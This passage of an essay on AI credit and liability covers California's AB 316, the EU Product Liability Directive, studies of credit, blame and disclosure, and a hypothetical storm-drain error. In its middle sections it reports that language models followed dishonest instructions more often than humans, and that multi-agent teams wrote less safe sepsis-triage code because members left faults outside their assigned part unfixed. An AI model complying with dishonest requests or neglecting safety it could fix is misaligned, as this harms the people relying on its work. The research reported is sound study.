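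The ban creates no new grounds for suing. Someone whose medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose must still show, for example, that the hospital or the developer was careless. A defendant may still argue that something else caused the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that another party was at fault. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences remain.

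The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell (2025), described it as a guardrail that would hold up as the technology changes. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems fair. The difficult cases will be about foreseeability. A developer whose agent deletes a customer's records can't argue that the agent did it by itself, but can argue that nobody could have predicted it. These arguments are nearly the same when a system is autonomous because its behaviour is unpredictable, so judges will have to decide how much of the old defence to allow as an argument about foreseeability. They could reasonably ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Any developer can foresee that an agent with permission to delete records might delete the wrong ones, even if nobody could have predicted the particular steps.

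AB 316 therefore shifts the loss only in cases where the argument that the AI acted autonomously would have succeeded. If no human was careless and no product was defective, the injured person still bears the loss.

### AI as a product in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more generous to injured people than the 1985 directive it replaces. It states explicitly that software is a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems. Under both directives, the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

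Under EU law, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. If a product keeps learning after it is sold, courts must consider how the learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. California's rule is narrower and only forbids defendants to argue in their defence that the machine acted independently.

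The rules also make it easier for injured people to prove their claims. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. This partly closes the "liability gaps" that worried the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. Manufacturers can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

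If the software inside a product came from another company, the injured person can claim from both the manufacturer and that company. A company that builds free software into its product is also liable for that software, but volunteers who publish software outside any business are exempt. A manufacturer can't use its terms of service to avoid liability to a person its product injured, as many software companies have tried to do.

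The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and businesses can't claim under it. Moffatt couldn't have used it to recover an airfare, and the Australian government couldn't have used it to claim against Deloitte over its footnotes.

The directive's coverage of bad advice is also unclear. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that injured a reader by advising people to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. The court held that the advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, because the error was in the information and not in the physical paper. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product.

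If an AI system drafts the engineer's groundwater report and wrongly calls the neighbours' well safe, the neighbours can't treat the report as a defective product, because it is information. They could argue that the AI system is the defective product, because software that gets safety-critical figures wrong is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The maker would cite the horseradish case in reply. The neighbours have the better argument if the maker sold the system for that kind of work, but a much weaker one if it sold a general-purpose chatbot with a warning to check the output. The engineer, who chose to rely on the draft, would remain the more obvious defendant under national negligence law.

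### Refusing credit and refusing the excuse

In California, an AI system can't be an inventor, and a company can't escape liability by blaming the system. Different legislators made these rules for different reasons, although both seem to treat AI as only a tool. Congress writes patent and copyright law for the whole United States, while the states make most of the law on injuries. If Congress allowed DABUS to be an inventor, AB 316, the California liability rule, would apply as before.

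The law already separates credit from liability among people. If a patented ladder collapses, the injured customer claims against the company that made it, and the inventor named on the patent normally pays nothing. An employer pays for a delivery driver's mistakes even if it has never credited the driver with anything. A legal system could therefore combine its decisions about credit and liability for AI in any of four ways.

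| Can the law name the AI as inventor or author? | Can a defendant blame the AI's autonomy? | Who owns the result? | Who bears the loss when it causes harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A human who qualifies, or nobody | Whoever made or used the AI, if they are otherwise liable |
| Yes | No | Probably the AI's owner | Whoever made or used the AI, if they are otherwise liable |
| No | Yes | A human who qualifies, or nobody | Often the injured person |
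| Yes | Yes | Probably the AI's owner | The injured person, unless the AI has money or insurance |

California has the first combination. Thaler was asking for the second, or at least his applications didn't require him to give up responsibility for what DABUS designed. Air Canada would have got the third if its argument had succeeded. That combination is the worst for the public, since a company could profit from a machine and leave customers with the machine's mistakes. The fourth would need legislators to make AI systems legal persons with assets of their own.

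The second combination is coherent, even though it may seem to treat a machine as independent when it invents a container but not when the container leaks. AB 316 leaves open whether the machine acted independently. Similarly, a dog owner in California must pay when the dog bites a postman, even if the dog acted on its own initiative. The rule concerns who should bear the cost of keeping a dog, so a court can apply it without judging what was in the dog's mind.

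The two decisions can still affect each other through what people put on record. If an applicant tells a patent office that a system worked without human involvement, anyone the product later injures can use that statement as evidence and ask why nobody checked the design. Conversely, an inventor who swears to having had a definite and complete idea of the product will find it hard to convince a jury later that nobody could have known what the AI had put in it.

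## Experiments on credit, disclosure and blame

A court can treat credit and liability as separate questions because separate laws govern them, but readers, clients and colleagues judge both at once. Many people who use AI at work fear that others will punish them for disclosing it, and that they will fare better if they keep quiet. Editors fear that crediting an AI system will dilute the responsibility of the humans. Researchers have tested all three concerns, mostly by giving people short invented scenarios that differ in one detail.

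### Less credit for the same contribution

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 IBM employees who had used generative AI. Each imagined writing a text at work with a partner, which was an AI system for 77 of them and a colleague for the other 78. They decided how to split the authorship for a range of contributions. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3, where the employee is the sole author, to +3, where the partner is. At −2 the partner gets an acknowledgement, at −1 second authorship, and at 0 an equal share.

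| What the partner did | Average score for an AI partner | Average score for a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Cut the less important ideas | −1.69 | −1.38 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Wrote all of it | 2.05 | 2.70 |

The AI scored significantly lower than the colleague on 11 of the 17 contributions. The gap on new ideas was not statistically significant. Participants explained the difference by saying that a colleague puts in effort, prompting takes some work, and a human decides whether to publish. One participant asked how they would reach out to an AI.

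Still, these employees were much more generous than journal editors. On average they would have made an AI that contributed new ideas the second author, which no journal in the survey by Kiermer and colleagues would allow. They also gave the AI more credit for a complete text it wrote unprompted (2.48) than for one they had asked for (1.85). One participant thought an AI couldn't write anything before a human had contributed, but AI agents now come close to doing so. If people keep giving more credit for unprompted work, they may want to credit these agents more.

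The main weakness is the sample, since all the participants worked for one technology company and almost a third worked on generative AI. They also didn't write anything. The scale had no option for disclosing the AI without crediting it, so an employee who only wanted readers to know about the AI had to choose an acknowledgement. The scores therefore probably overstate how much credit people want to give.

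Real collaborators also have to notice a contribution before they can credit it. Ye cites research suggesting that AI may have little influence on a project's overall direction but more on small decisions, which users don't always recognise.

### Less credit for success, full blame for failure

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued that a person must put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit for a good result, but need only be careless to deserve blame for a bad one. Someone who publishes a chatbot's text after a quick look has done little to earn praise if it helps people, but is as blameworthy as ever if it harms them.

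They warn that this could create "achievement gaps", in which professionals use AI to produce useful work that nobody can claim as an achievement. If they are right, the principle that credit and accountability entail each other fails for AI-assisted work, because the human keeps all the accountability but loses part of the credit.

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 on 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. In some versions Robin wrote the post by hand, in others a standard chatbot wrote it, and in others a chatbot personalised with Robin's earlier writing did. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

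| Change compared with writing by hand | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard chatbot | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
| Credit, personalised model | −4.2* | −7.2* | −6.7* |
| Blame, standard chatbot | +11.4 | +5.5* | −3.1* |
| Blame, personalised model | +13.2 | +2.7* | +2.2* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Using a standard chatbot reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but did not significantly reduce the blame in any of them. British participants even blamed Robin more for using AI. One American wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Singapore isn't in the table because a programming error spoiled the groups that read about Robin writing by hand.

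This supports the asymmetry for careless users, but Robin was careless in every version, so the experiment can't show how people would judge an engineer who checked an AI's draft thoroughly and still missed an error. The researchers also excluded nearly three in ten of the British and American participants, mostly for failing a comprehension question. The data are from the summer of 2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

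Personalisation restored most of the credit, apparently because people saw Robin's past work in the result. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* found the same for paintings. Its 774 British participants, across two studies, judged identical pictures and gave the artist more credit when they believed the AI had learned from the artist's own work. An engineer could therefore claim more credit for a report by an AI trained on the engineer's old reports, but the client would not learn from this whether anyone had checked the new one.

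### Does naming the AI shift the blame?

Robin's readers knew about the AI and still blamed Robin, which is good evidence against the fear that disclosing AI use lets people escape blame. Other studies are less reassuring about how people divide responsibility when the AI did a large share of the work.

Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, asked 602 participants about a writer who received a little, some or a lot of help with a short novel from a person or generative AI. The more help the writer had, the less authorship and responsibility participants assigned to the writer, and whether the helper was a person or AI made no difference. But they held an AI helper less responsible than a human helper for the same work. When the helper was AI, participants may therefore have assigned some of the writer's lost responsibility to nobody. This is only suggestive,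 because they rated each party separately and didn't divide a fixed total. The study also concerned a novel, which can't be wrong in the way a contamination figure can.

The wording of a credit can also affect how people assign responsibility. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, by Epstein, Levine and colleagues, started from an AI-generated portrait that Christie's sold for $432,000. People who saw the AI as more human-like assigned more responsibility to it. Describing the AI as an agent rather than a tool also changed people's views, shifting responsibility from the artist towards the people who had built the technology.

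That study was about a successful artwork, so it may not predict how people assign blame for a fatal mistake. But it gives some support for labeling an AI's help "Assisted-by" rather than "Co-authored-by".

### Cheating through a machine

People may also feel less responsible when a machine does the work. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave more than 8,000 participants a chance to cheat for money in the 13 experiments reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves.

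Other participants delegated the reporting to a machine. When they had to write explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", about 75% stayed honest. When they only had to choose a goal between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, 12% to 16% did. Writing a rule that turns a 2 into a 6 requires stating the lie, whereas someone who chooses "profit" can get a false report without specifying it.

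The researchers also had people write plain-language instructions for human helpers and language models. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the machines were often more likely than the humans to follow fully dishonest instructions. In the die task, 93% of the machines complied, compared with 42% of the humans. In a tax-reporting game, the figures were 61% and 26%. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

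These results matter for treating AI as a subcontractor, because a human subcontractor asked to fake a figure has a fair chance of refusing, and the models in this study were much less likely to refuse. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

Participants in these experiments were anonymous, had little at stake and answered to nobody. Professionals who sign their work have to answer for it, and this seems to change how they use machines. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes research on software that advises doctors, in which people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, more than novices or experts did. Making participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced this overreliance. This supports having a named person sign off on the work, regardless of how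 it is credited.

The Köbis experiments didn't vary whether anyone named the AI, so they show a risk of delegating to AI. An engineer who delegates takes that risk even if the title page doesn't mention the AI.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

When several AI agents share a job, a similar problem can arise among them. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported that teams of agents can do better work than one agent but behave less safely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and a remedy.

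In their main test, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose these figures so that no program could do both, and they measured how many cases each program caught. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, usually running each setup about 30 times for each of five Claude models.

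With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. For two other recent models the gap was about 35 points, and for the remaining two it was 5 or less. Team members often never ran the finished program. When a team member noticed that the program was missing patients, it was less likely than a lone agent to fix the problem, because the fault lay outside its assigned part. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people since the 1960s and call it diffusion of responsibility.

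The researchers tried several remedies:

- Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
- Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap.
- Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points on average. The lead was less reliable with two of the models.
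- Combining the lead with a written safety specification from the manager raised it by about 32 points and was the most reliable remedy.

Most of the lead's effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. So the lead seems to have worked by getting an agent to do those things. The specification worked differently, apparently by making each agent more cautious.

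The failure of "everyone is responsible" raises a concern for journals, because the ACM and the ICMJE both rely on every author being accountable for the whole paper. But the result from language models may not apply to scientists, who have reputations to lose. The safety lead is closer to Rennie's guarantor, though nobody could hold an agent in that role accountable for doing the job badly.

The evidence has limits. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from their records, with access to each run's outcome. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller, and diffusion of responsibility explained it less well.

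Together with the studies of Robin and the novelist, this suggests that the fear that credit dilutes responsibility is partly justified. Openly using an AI doesn't seem to protect a careless person from blame, but responsibility does seem to weaken when several parties share a job and nobody in particular has to check the whole. A credit line with two names makes it easier to overlook that nobody has this duty, but naming a checker on the same page would largely solve the problem.

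### What disclosure costs

In experiments, people placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who said nothing about it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports this result from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who judged professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when they disclosed using AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use.

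Neither softer wording nor compulsory disclosure removed the penalty. Participants who frequently used AI still imposed it, though people who liked technology or thought AI accurate imposed a smaller one. The main weakness of this evidence is that most participants judged strangers in brief scenarios. A client who has worked with an engineer for ten years has other reasons to trust them, and may care less about one sentence on AI.

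Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They asked 130 Americans about a human resources manager who says she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 76 found something inappropriate about it. Those 76 said that the practice was unusual, that she wasn't doing her job properly, or that it seemed insincere. A vignette experiment and a replication then confirmed that disclosure made the behavior seem less normal, less proper and less sincere, and also lowered trust.

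The interviews are weaker evidence than the experiments because the researchers' questions already described the kinds of concern they were looking for. ChatGPT also scored the answers, and the researchers checked its work. They disclosed this in their methods section.

If people distrust AI use partly because it is unusual, the penalty should shrink as it becomes normal. The researchers left this open in their account for the University of Arizona. The suspicion that someone took the easy way out may last longer, since it doesn't depend on how many others use AI.

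Studies of news and social media mostly agree, but some of them complicate the picture:

- Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that learning about the AI affected readers more than any reassurance that humans had checked the work.
- Kusters, ElKattan and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that trust fell after a detailed disclosure but not after a single line. They had only 40 participants, so a small effect of the single line could have escaped them. About two-thirds of the participants said they preferred the detailed version.
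- Carney, Riveros and Tully combined data on real TikTok videos with six experiments. According to a summary by the survey company Prolific, labels on AI-generated videos reduced engagement because viewers thought the creators had made less effort, and signs of greater effort softened the effect.
- Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which an AI label made people find a task less meaningful and want to contribute less to it.

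The result from Kusters and colleagues is awkward for anyone who wants better disclosure, because the precise statements that help readers most may also reduce trust in the writer more than vaguer ones do. But the same participants checked sources more often after either kind of disclosure, which is what disclosure is for. Lower trust is also sometimes justified, as with Deloitte's first report, whose readers trusted its footnotes too much.

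### Does hiding it pay?

Workers already act as if disclosing their use of AI could hurt them. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* reports that some employees would be embarrassed if colleagues knew they had used a code assistant. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which 450 American freelancers, hired through Upwork, sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. A human evaluator's opinion influenced whether they would get more work. When the evaluator could see how much the freelancers relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and sorted the images less accurately.

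This field experiment is stronger evidence than a hypothetical scenario because the workers had something to lose. It also shows that visibility can make work worse, since the workers gave up useful help to look competent. But sorting images is simple work, and the experiment measured the workers' fears without testing whether clients would have punished them.

Misunderstandings between freelancers and clients make freelancers less likely to disclose AI use. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) draws on interviews with 41 freelancers and surveys of freelancers and of 145 clients. Many freelancers mentioned AI only if a client asked, because they assumed clients could tell anyway. Clients were much less sure that they could tell, and preferred to be told without asking. These findings are self-reported, but they suggest that a clear question about AI use in the contract would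 produce more honesty than an appeal to openness.

In the Schilke and Reimann experiments, people lost more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. But if exposure would lose a consultant twice as much trust as disclosure, hiding AI use still loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is below one half. For ordinary work, the chance is far lower than that. Most scientific papers with signs of AI writing contain no disclosure, and their authors rarely face consequences.

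People are less likely to benefit from hiding their use of AI when the work contains an error that anyone can find. An invented precedent will probably be discovered, and courts have treated lawyers who then kept quiet more harshly than those who owned up. So the fear that people benefit from non-disclosure is mostly correct for work that looks sound, including work with errors that are hard to see, but mostly wrong for work with a fake citation. Users often don't know which kind they have.

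*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that voluntary disclosure can't become a workable standard under these conditions. It draws on the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer an average price and the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, readers can't tell careful AI use from careless use, so they think less of everyone who admits to it. Careful users then have a reason to stop admitting it, and readers learn even less from a disclosure statement or its absence. Peer reviewers are even worse off where journals ban AI, because those who used it can't admit it without breaking the rules and the rest can't prove they didn't use it.

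Compulsory disclosure is the obvious remedy, and the paper also recommends that evaluators stop penalising people who use AI openly and do strong work. A rule alone wouldn't be enough, since Schilke and Reimann found that people were penalised even when disclosure was compulsory. But their participants judged someone who disclosed AI use against someone who didn't. If every engineer's report had to state how its authors used AI, a statement would no longer single anyone out, and clients would have to compare the statements. None of these experiments tested that situation.

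## One error followed through each model

The errors in Deloitte's footnotes, Schwartz's precedents and Engineer A's plans were of different kinds and fell under different rules, so it is hard to tell how much the crediting model mattered in each. A hypothetical case can keep the error the same and change only the crediting model.

Suppose a town hires an engineering consultancy to size a new storm drain, and an AI agent drafts most of the flood report. The survey file gives the area that drains to the site as 120 hectares. The agent misreads this as 120 acres and converts it to 49 hectares. Its later steps are all right, but the flow is proportional to the area, so the report recommends a drain that can carry 4 cubic metres of water a second when the town needs 10. An engineer at the firm seals the report, and the town builds the drain. Two years later, the high street floods in a storm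 that the right drain would have handled. The town has to pay for the $2 million loss unless it can recover the money from someone else.

A thousandfold error would probably have looked absurd, but four cubic metres a second is a believable flow for a small town, and the rest of the report is consistent with it.

### Who checks, pays and corrects

Under the tool model, the firm tells the town about the agent only if their contract requires it. The engineer has to check the report and will probably do so once it is finished. By then the area is one entry in a long table, and a reader can't tell that 49 hectares is wrong without opening the survey file. The firm pays for the damage and issues a corrected report. Anyone who wants to know where the acres came from needs the agent's log, which the firm may not have kept.

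Under the subcontractor model, the firm tells the town about the agent before the work starts, and the town may have to approve its use. The firm must also supervise the agent while it works. It would be sensible to have the agent stop after listing its inputs, before it calculates anything. The engineer then has half a dozen numbers to compare with the survey file and a much better chance of noticing the mistake. If the mistake still gets through, the firm pays for it. A human subcontractor would normally have to redo the calculation without charge and explain what happened, but here the firm has to do both.

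If the title page names the agent as a co-author, the town learns of its involvement only on delivery and isn't told which chapters it wrote. The human author may treat the drainage chapter as a colleague's work and read it mainly for clarity. After the flood, the consultancy might argue that it is responsible only for the human's chapters. If a court agreed, the town would bear the rest of the loss, since it can't claim from the agent. But auditors can divide responsibility this way only with another firm that has accepted its part. A court would more likely make the consultancy pay for the whole loss.

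The weaker form of the contributor model could do better. Suppose a line in the report credits the agent with the drainage calculations and names the engineer who compared its inputs with the survey. The humans remain fully answerable, and the town knows where to look for the error. The engineer also has to either make the comparison or sign a false statement.

On the component reading, the firm records which model it used, the version, the files the model read and the steps it took. This helps most after the flood, because the firm can search for other reports in which the same version converted areas. If there are 40 and each costs $500 in engineering time to recheck, the firm can recheck them all for $20,000, perhaps before the next storm.

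A list of model names wouldn't be enough to explain the flood. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing multi-agent AI systems, aims to trace a bad outcome to its cause from a record of each agent's actions and duties. For the drain, that record would have to include the survey file, the misread unit and the engineer's approval.

| Model | Does the town know beforehand? | Who must check? | Who pays the $2 million? | Who corrects the report? | What record remains? |
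|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Only if the contract requires it | The engineer who seals the report | The firm | The firm | The sealed report and any logs the firm kept |
| Subcontractor | Usually, and it may have to approve | The firm, during the work and at the end | The firm, which may try to recover some from the vendor | The firm | The approval, the instructions and the supervisor's notes |
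| Contributor, as author | No, it learns on delivery | In principle all the authors | The firm, unless a court lets it disown the agent's chapters | The human authors | The agent's name |
| Contributor, as named contributor | No, it learns on delivery | The human authors | The firm | The human authors | The agent's name and tasks |
| Component | Not necessarily | The engineer who seals the report | The firm | The firm, which can also find similar reports | The model, version, inputs and steps |

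### What the firm could recover from the vendor

A human subcontractor who confused acres with hectares would probably owe the firm compensation. If that subcontractor had $1 million of insurance, the firm could hope to recover half the loss. An AI vendor's contract usually rules out such a recovery.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* made customers responsible for deciding whether an output suited their purpose, and warned them not to rely on its factual claims without checking them independently. Anthropic didn't promise that outputs were accurate. It excluded liability for consequential losses and capped its liability for other losses at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent.

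OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 is similar. The customer is solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of the output, and OpenAI's liability is capped at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event that caused the claim, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The version dated 1 January 2026 kept the 12-month cap, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. It also kept the exceptions, which ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) reproduces.

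Suppose the firm paid its vendor $30,000 in the relevant year. Under either contract it could normally recover at most $30,000, which is 1.5% of the loss, and would bear the other $1.97 million. To raise the cap to $2 million, it would have to spend $2 million a year on the vendor's services.

Even $30,000 is optimistic, and the firm would most likely recover nothing. The vendor would argue that money the firm owes the town is a consequential loss, which both contracts exclude. The firm would also have to show that the vendor broke a promise or was careless, and neither vendor promised a correct catchment area.

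Both vendors promise to cover customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, and the cap doesn't apply to this promise. It doesn't cover a wrong number, but if the agent had copied another consultancy's flood map into the report, the firm might have recovered the whole cost of the resulting claim.

Customers make promises to vendors too. An OpenAI customer must cover outsiders' claims relating to "Customer Content", a heading under which the agreement deals with both inputs and outputs. If the shopkeepers on the high street sued OpenAI over the drain, the firm might have to pay OpenAI's costs, with no cap on the amount.

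OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, also make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. Customers must set clear instructions and limits, review the agents' actions, and match their oversight to the task and its possible consequences. They are therefore expected to supervise an agent as they would a subcontractor, but can recover little more than the price of a tool.

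The town hasn't signed either contract and could sue the vendor directly. In California, AB 316 would stop the vendor from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the town would still have to prove its case. It would be much easier to sue the firm, which promised the town a competent report.

### When a signer has reason to check

The share of the loss that falls on the signer also affects whether anyone checks. Let *p* be the chance that the report contains a serious error, *d* the chance that a check finds it, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *s* the share of that loss the signer bears. Without a check, the signer expects to lose *s* × *p* × *L*. With a check, an error gets through only if the check misses it, so the expected loss falls to *s* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The saving is the difference between the two, and a signer who thinks only about money checks when

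*s* × *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose 2% of such reports contain an error this serious, a check finds 80% of these errors, and checking costs $8,000. If an error causes a $2 million loss, a signer who bears all of it avoids losses of 0.02 × 0.8 × $2,000,000 = $32,000 on average by checking, so the check is worth its cost. A signer who bears a fifth of the loss avoids only $6,400, and checking stops being worthwhile for the signer once their share falls below a quarter. Sharing the blame can therefore lead a signer to skip a check that would save all the parties together four times what it costs.

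This is a serious objection to giving an AI system a real share of the blame. But a byline alone doesn't change the signer's share. If the town can claim the full $2 million from the firm, the firm has the same reason to check the work, whoever is named on the title page. Checking stops only if a court or contract moves part of the loss, or if the signer wrongly believes that the AI's name has done so. The experiment on novelists with AI helpers suggests that some people may make this mistake.

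The vendors' caps leave the firm with at least 98.5% of the loss, so it has almost the full incentive to check. They weaken the vendor's incentive to prevent errors, although it is in the best position to make them rarer for all its customers at once. With at most $30,000 at stake and a 2% chance of error, the vendor expects to lose no more than $600 on the flood report. Its reputation gives it a stronger reason to improve than the contract does.

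Liability doesn't always give the firm enough reason to check, either. An uninsured firm with $300,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so it expects to save only $4,800 by checking. An insured firm may lose little more than its deductible, though its insurer could insist on checks. The engineer who seals the report may not pay any of the loss but can lose their licence, which is one reason to require a named person's sign-off.

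Better models also weaken the reason to check. With the other numbers unchanged, checking costs more than it saves when fewer than one report in 200 contains a serious error. Skipping the check would be sensible if the signer knew the error rate for this kind of report, but a firm that stops checking also stops collecting the evidence it needs to know that rate.

A record of what the agent did makes checking cheaper. If the engineer knows that the agent converted the areas, comparing them with the survey might cost $500. Even if the comparison finds only half of the serious errors, a signer who bears a fifth of the loss saves $4,000 on average and so has good reason to make it.

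### Can anyone be responsible for a learning machine?

The checking rule assumes that somebody can fairly bear the loss. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that with machines that learn, often nobody can.

On his account, people are responsible only for what they control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. A manufacturer normally passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the user is responsible, and if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning has no such manual. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the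 lift had changed its own settings after installation.

Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose control as programming changes. A programmer who writes each instruction can find and fix every mistake. One who trains a neural network can only test how it behaves, and one who releases an autonomous agent may not hear about a mistake until much later. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas can't bridge.

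In the flood case, neither the firm nor the vendor could have predicted that the agent would misread this file. The engineer didn't need to predict it, because the report was on the engineer's desk before anyone dug a trench, whereas the lift's decision affected its passengers immediately. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states a "downstream principle" that fits here, under which whoever receives a result is responsible for accepting it. The paper applies it to agents that take results from models and other software. An engineer at the end of such a chain controls whether to accept the result, even without controlling how the agent reached it.

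This reply doesn't cover cases in which a machine acts before anyone can check its work. In those cases, it helps to separate compensation from blame. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument, but a firm can promise to pay for errors it couldn't foresee, and the EU makes manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of carelessness. Matthias also notes that society already spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance. Such arrangements can pay for the town to rebuild its drain without showing that anyone deserves blame.

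Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes sceptics about such gaps from those who accept them but aren't worried and those who think they need attention. *The ethics of autonomous technologies* takes the sceptical side. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility. In the flood case, the town could reasonably demand answers from the engineer, the firm's managers and the vendor. The checking rule shows a danger in that abundance, because everyone may skip the check if each expects someone else to answer.

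Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, give the objection a mathematical form. They set four conditions for any scheme that places responsibility with individual people or agents:

- nobody is responsible without having contributed to the outcome;
- nobody's responsibility exceeds their ability to foresee it;
- at least one party has more than trivial responsibility;
- the shares add up to the whole.

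The paper proves that no such scheme can meet all four conditions when humans and AI agents influence each other in a loop and the agents' autonomy is above a threshold. It measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two scores, one for how far the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how far it forms its beliefs independently of the supervisor. For a loop of one engineer and one agent, the threshold is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.8 on unapproved actions and 0.9 on independent beliefs has an autonomy of 0.72, which is above the threshold. If the engineer's approvals cut the score for unapproved actions to 0.3, autonomy falls to 0.27, and a scheme can again meet all four conditions.

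Above the threshold, one condition must be dropped. The law often drops the limit on foresight when deciding who pays, as when an employer must compensate the victim of an employee's unexpected mistake. The theorem is a stronger objection to blaming someone than to making them pay, correct the report and explain it. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest shared arrangements such as joint and several liability, under which courts can hold several defendants liable for the same harm. If one party is an agent without money, the others would have to pay everything, which gives them a full incentive to check.

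### The person who absorbs the blame

Even if someone can answer for the work, it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having little control, and the technology's reputation survives.

Her oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had ignored trouble with the filters for weeks. Many newspapers still blamed "human error". Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were used to monitoring it. They had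 less than four and a half minutes to respond. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's original automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Attention still turned quickly to the safety driver, who had been looking down.

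An engineer can end up in the same position. Suppose the firm hands a junior engineer the agent's 300-page flood report on Friday and expects a sealed copy on Monday. The engineer's licence is at stake, but there is no time for a proper check, so threatening a bigger penalty won't improve it. The seal then protects the firm's decision to save money on checking.

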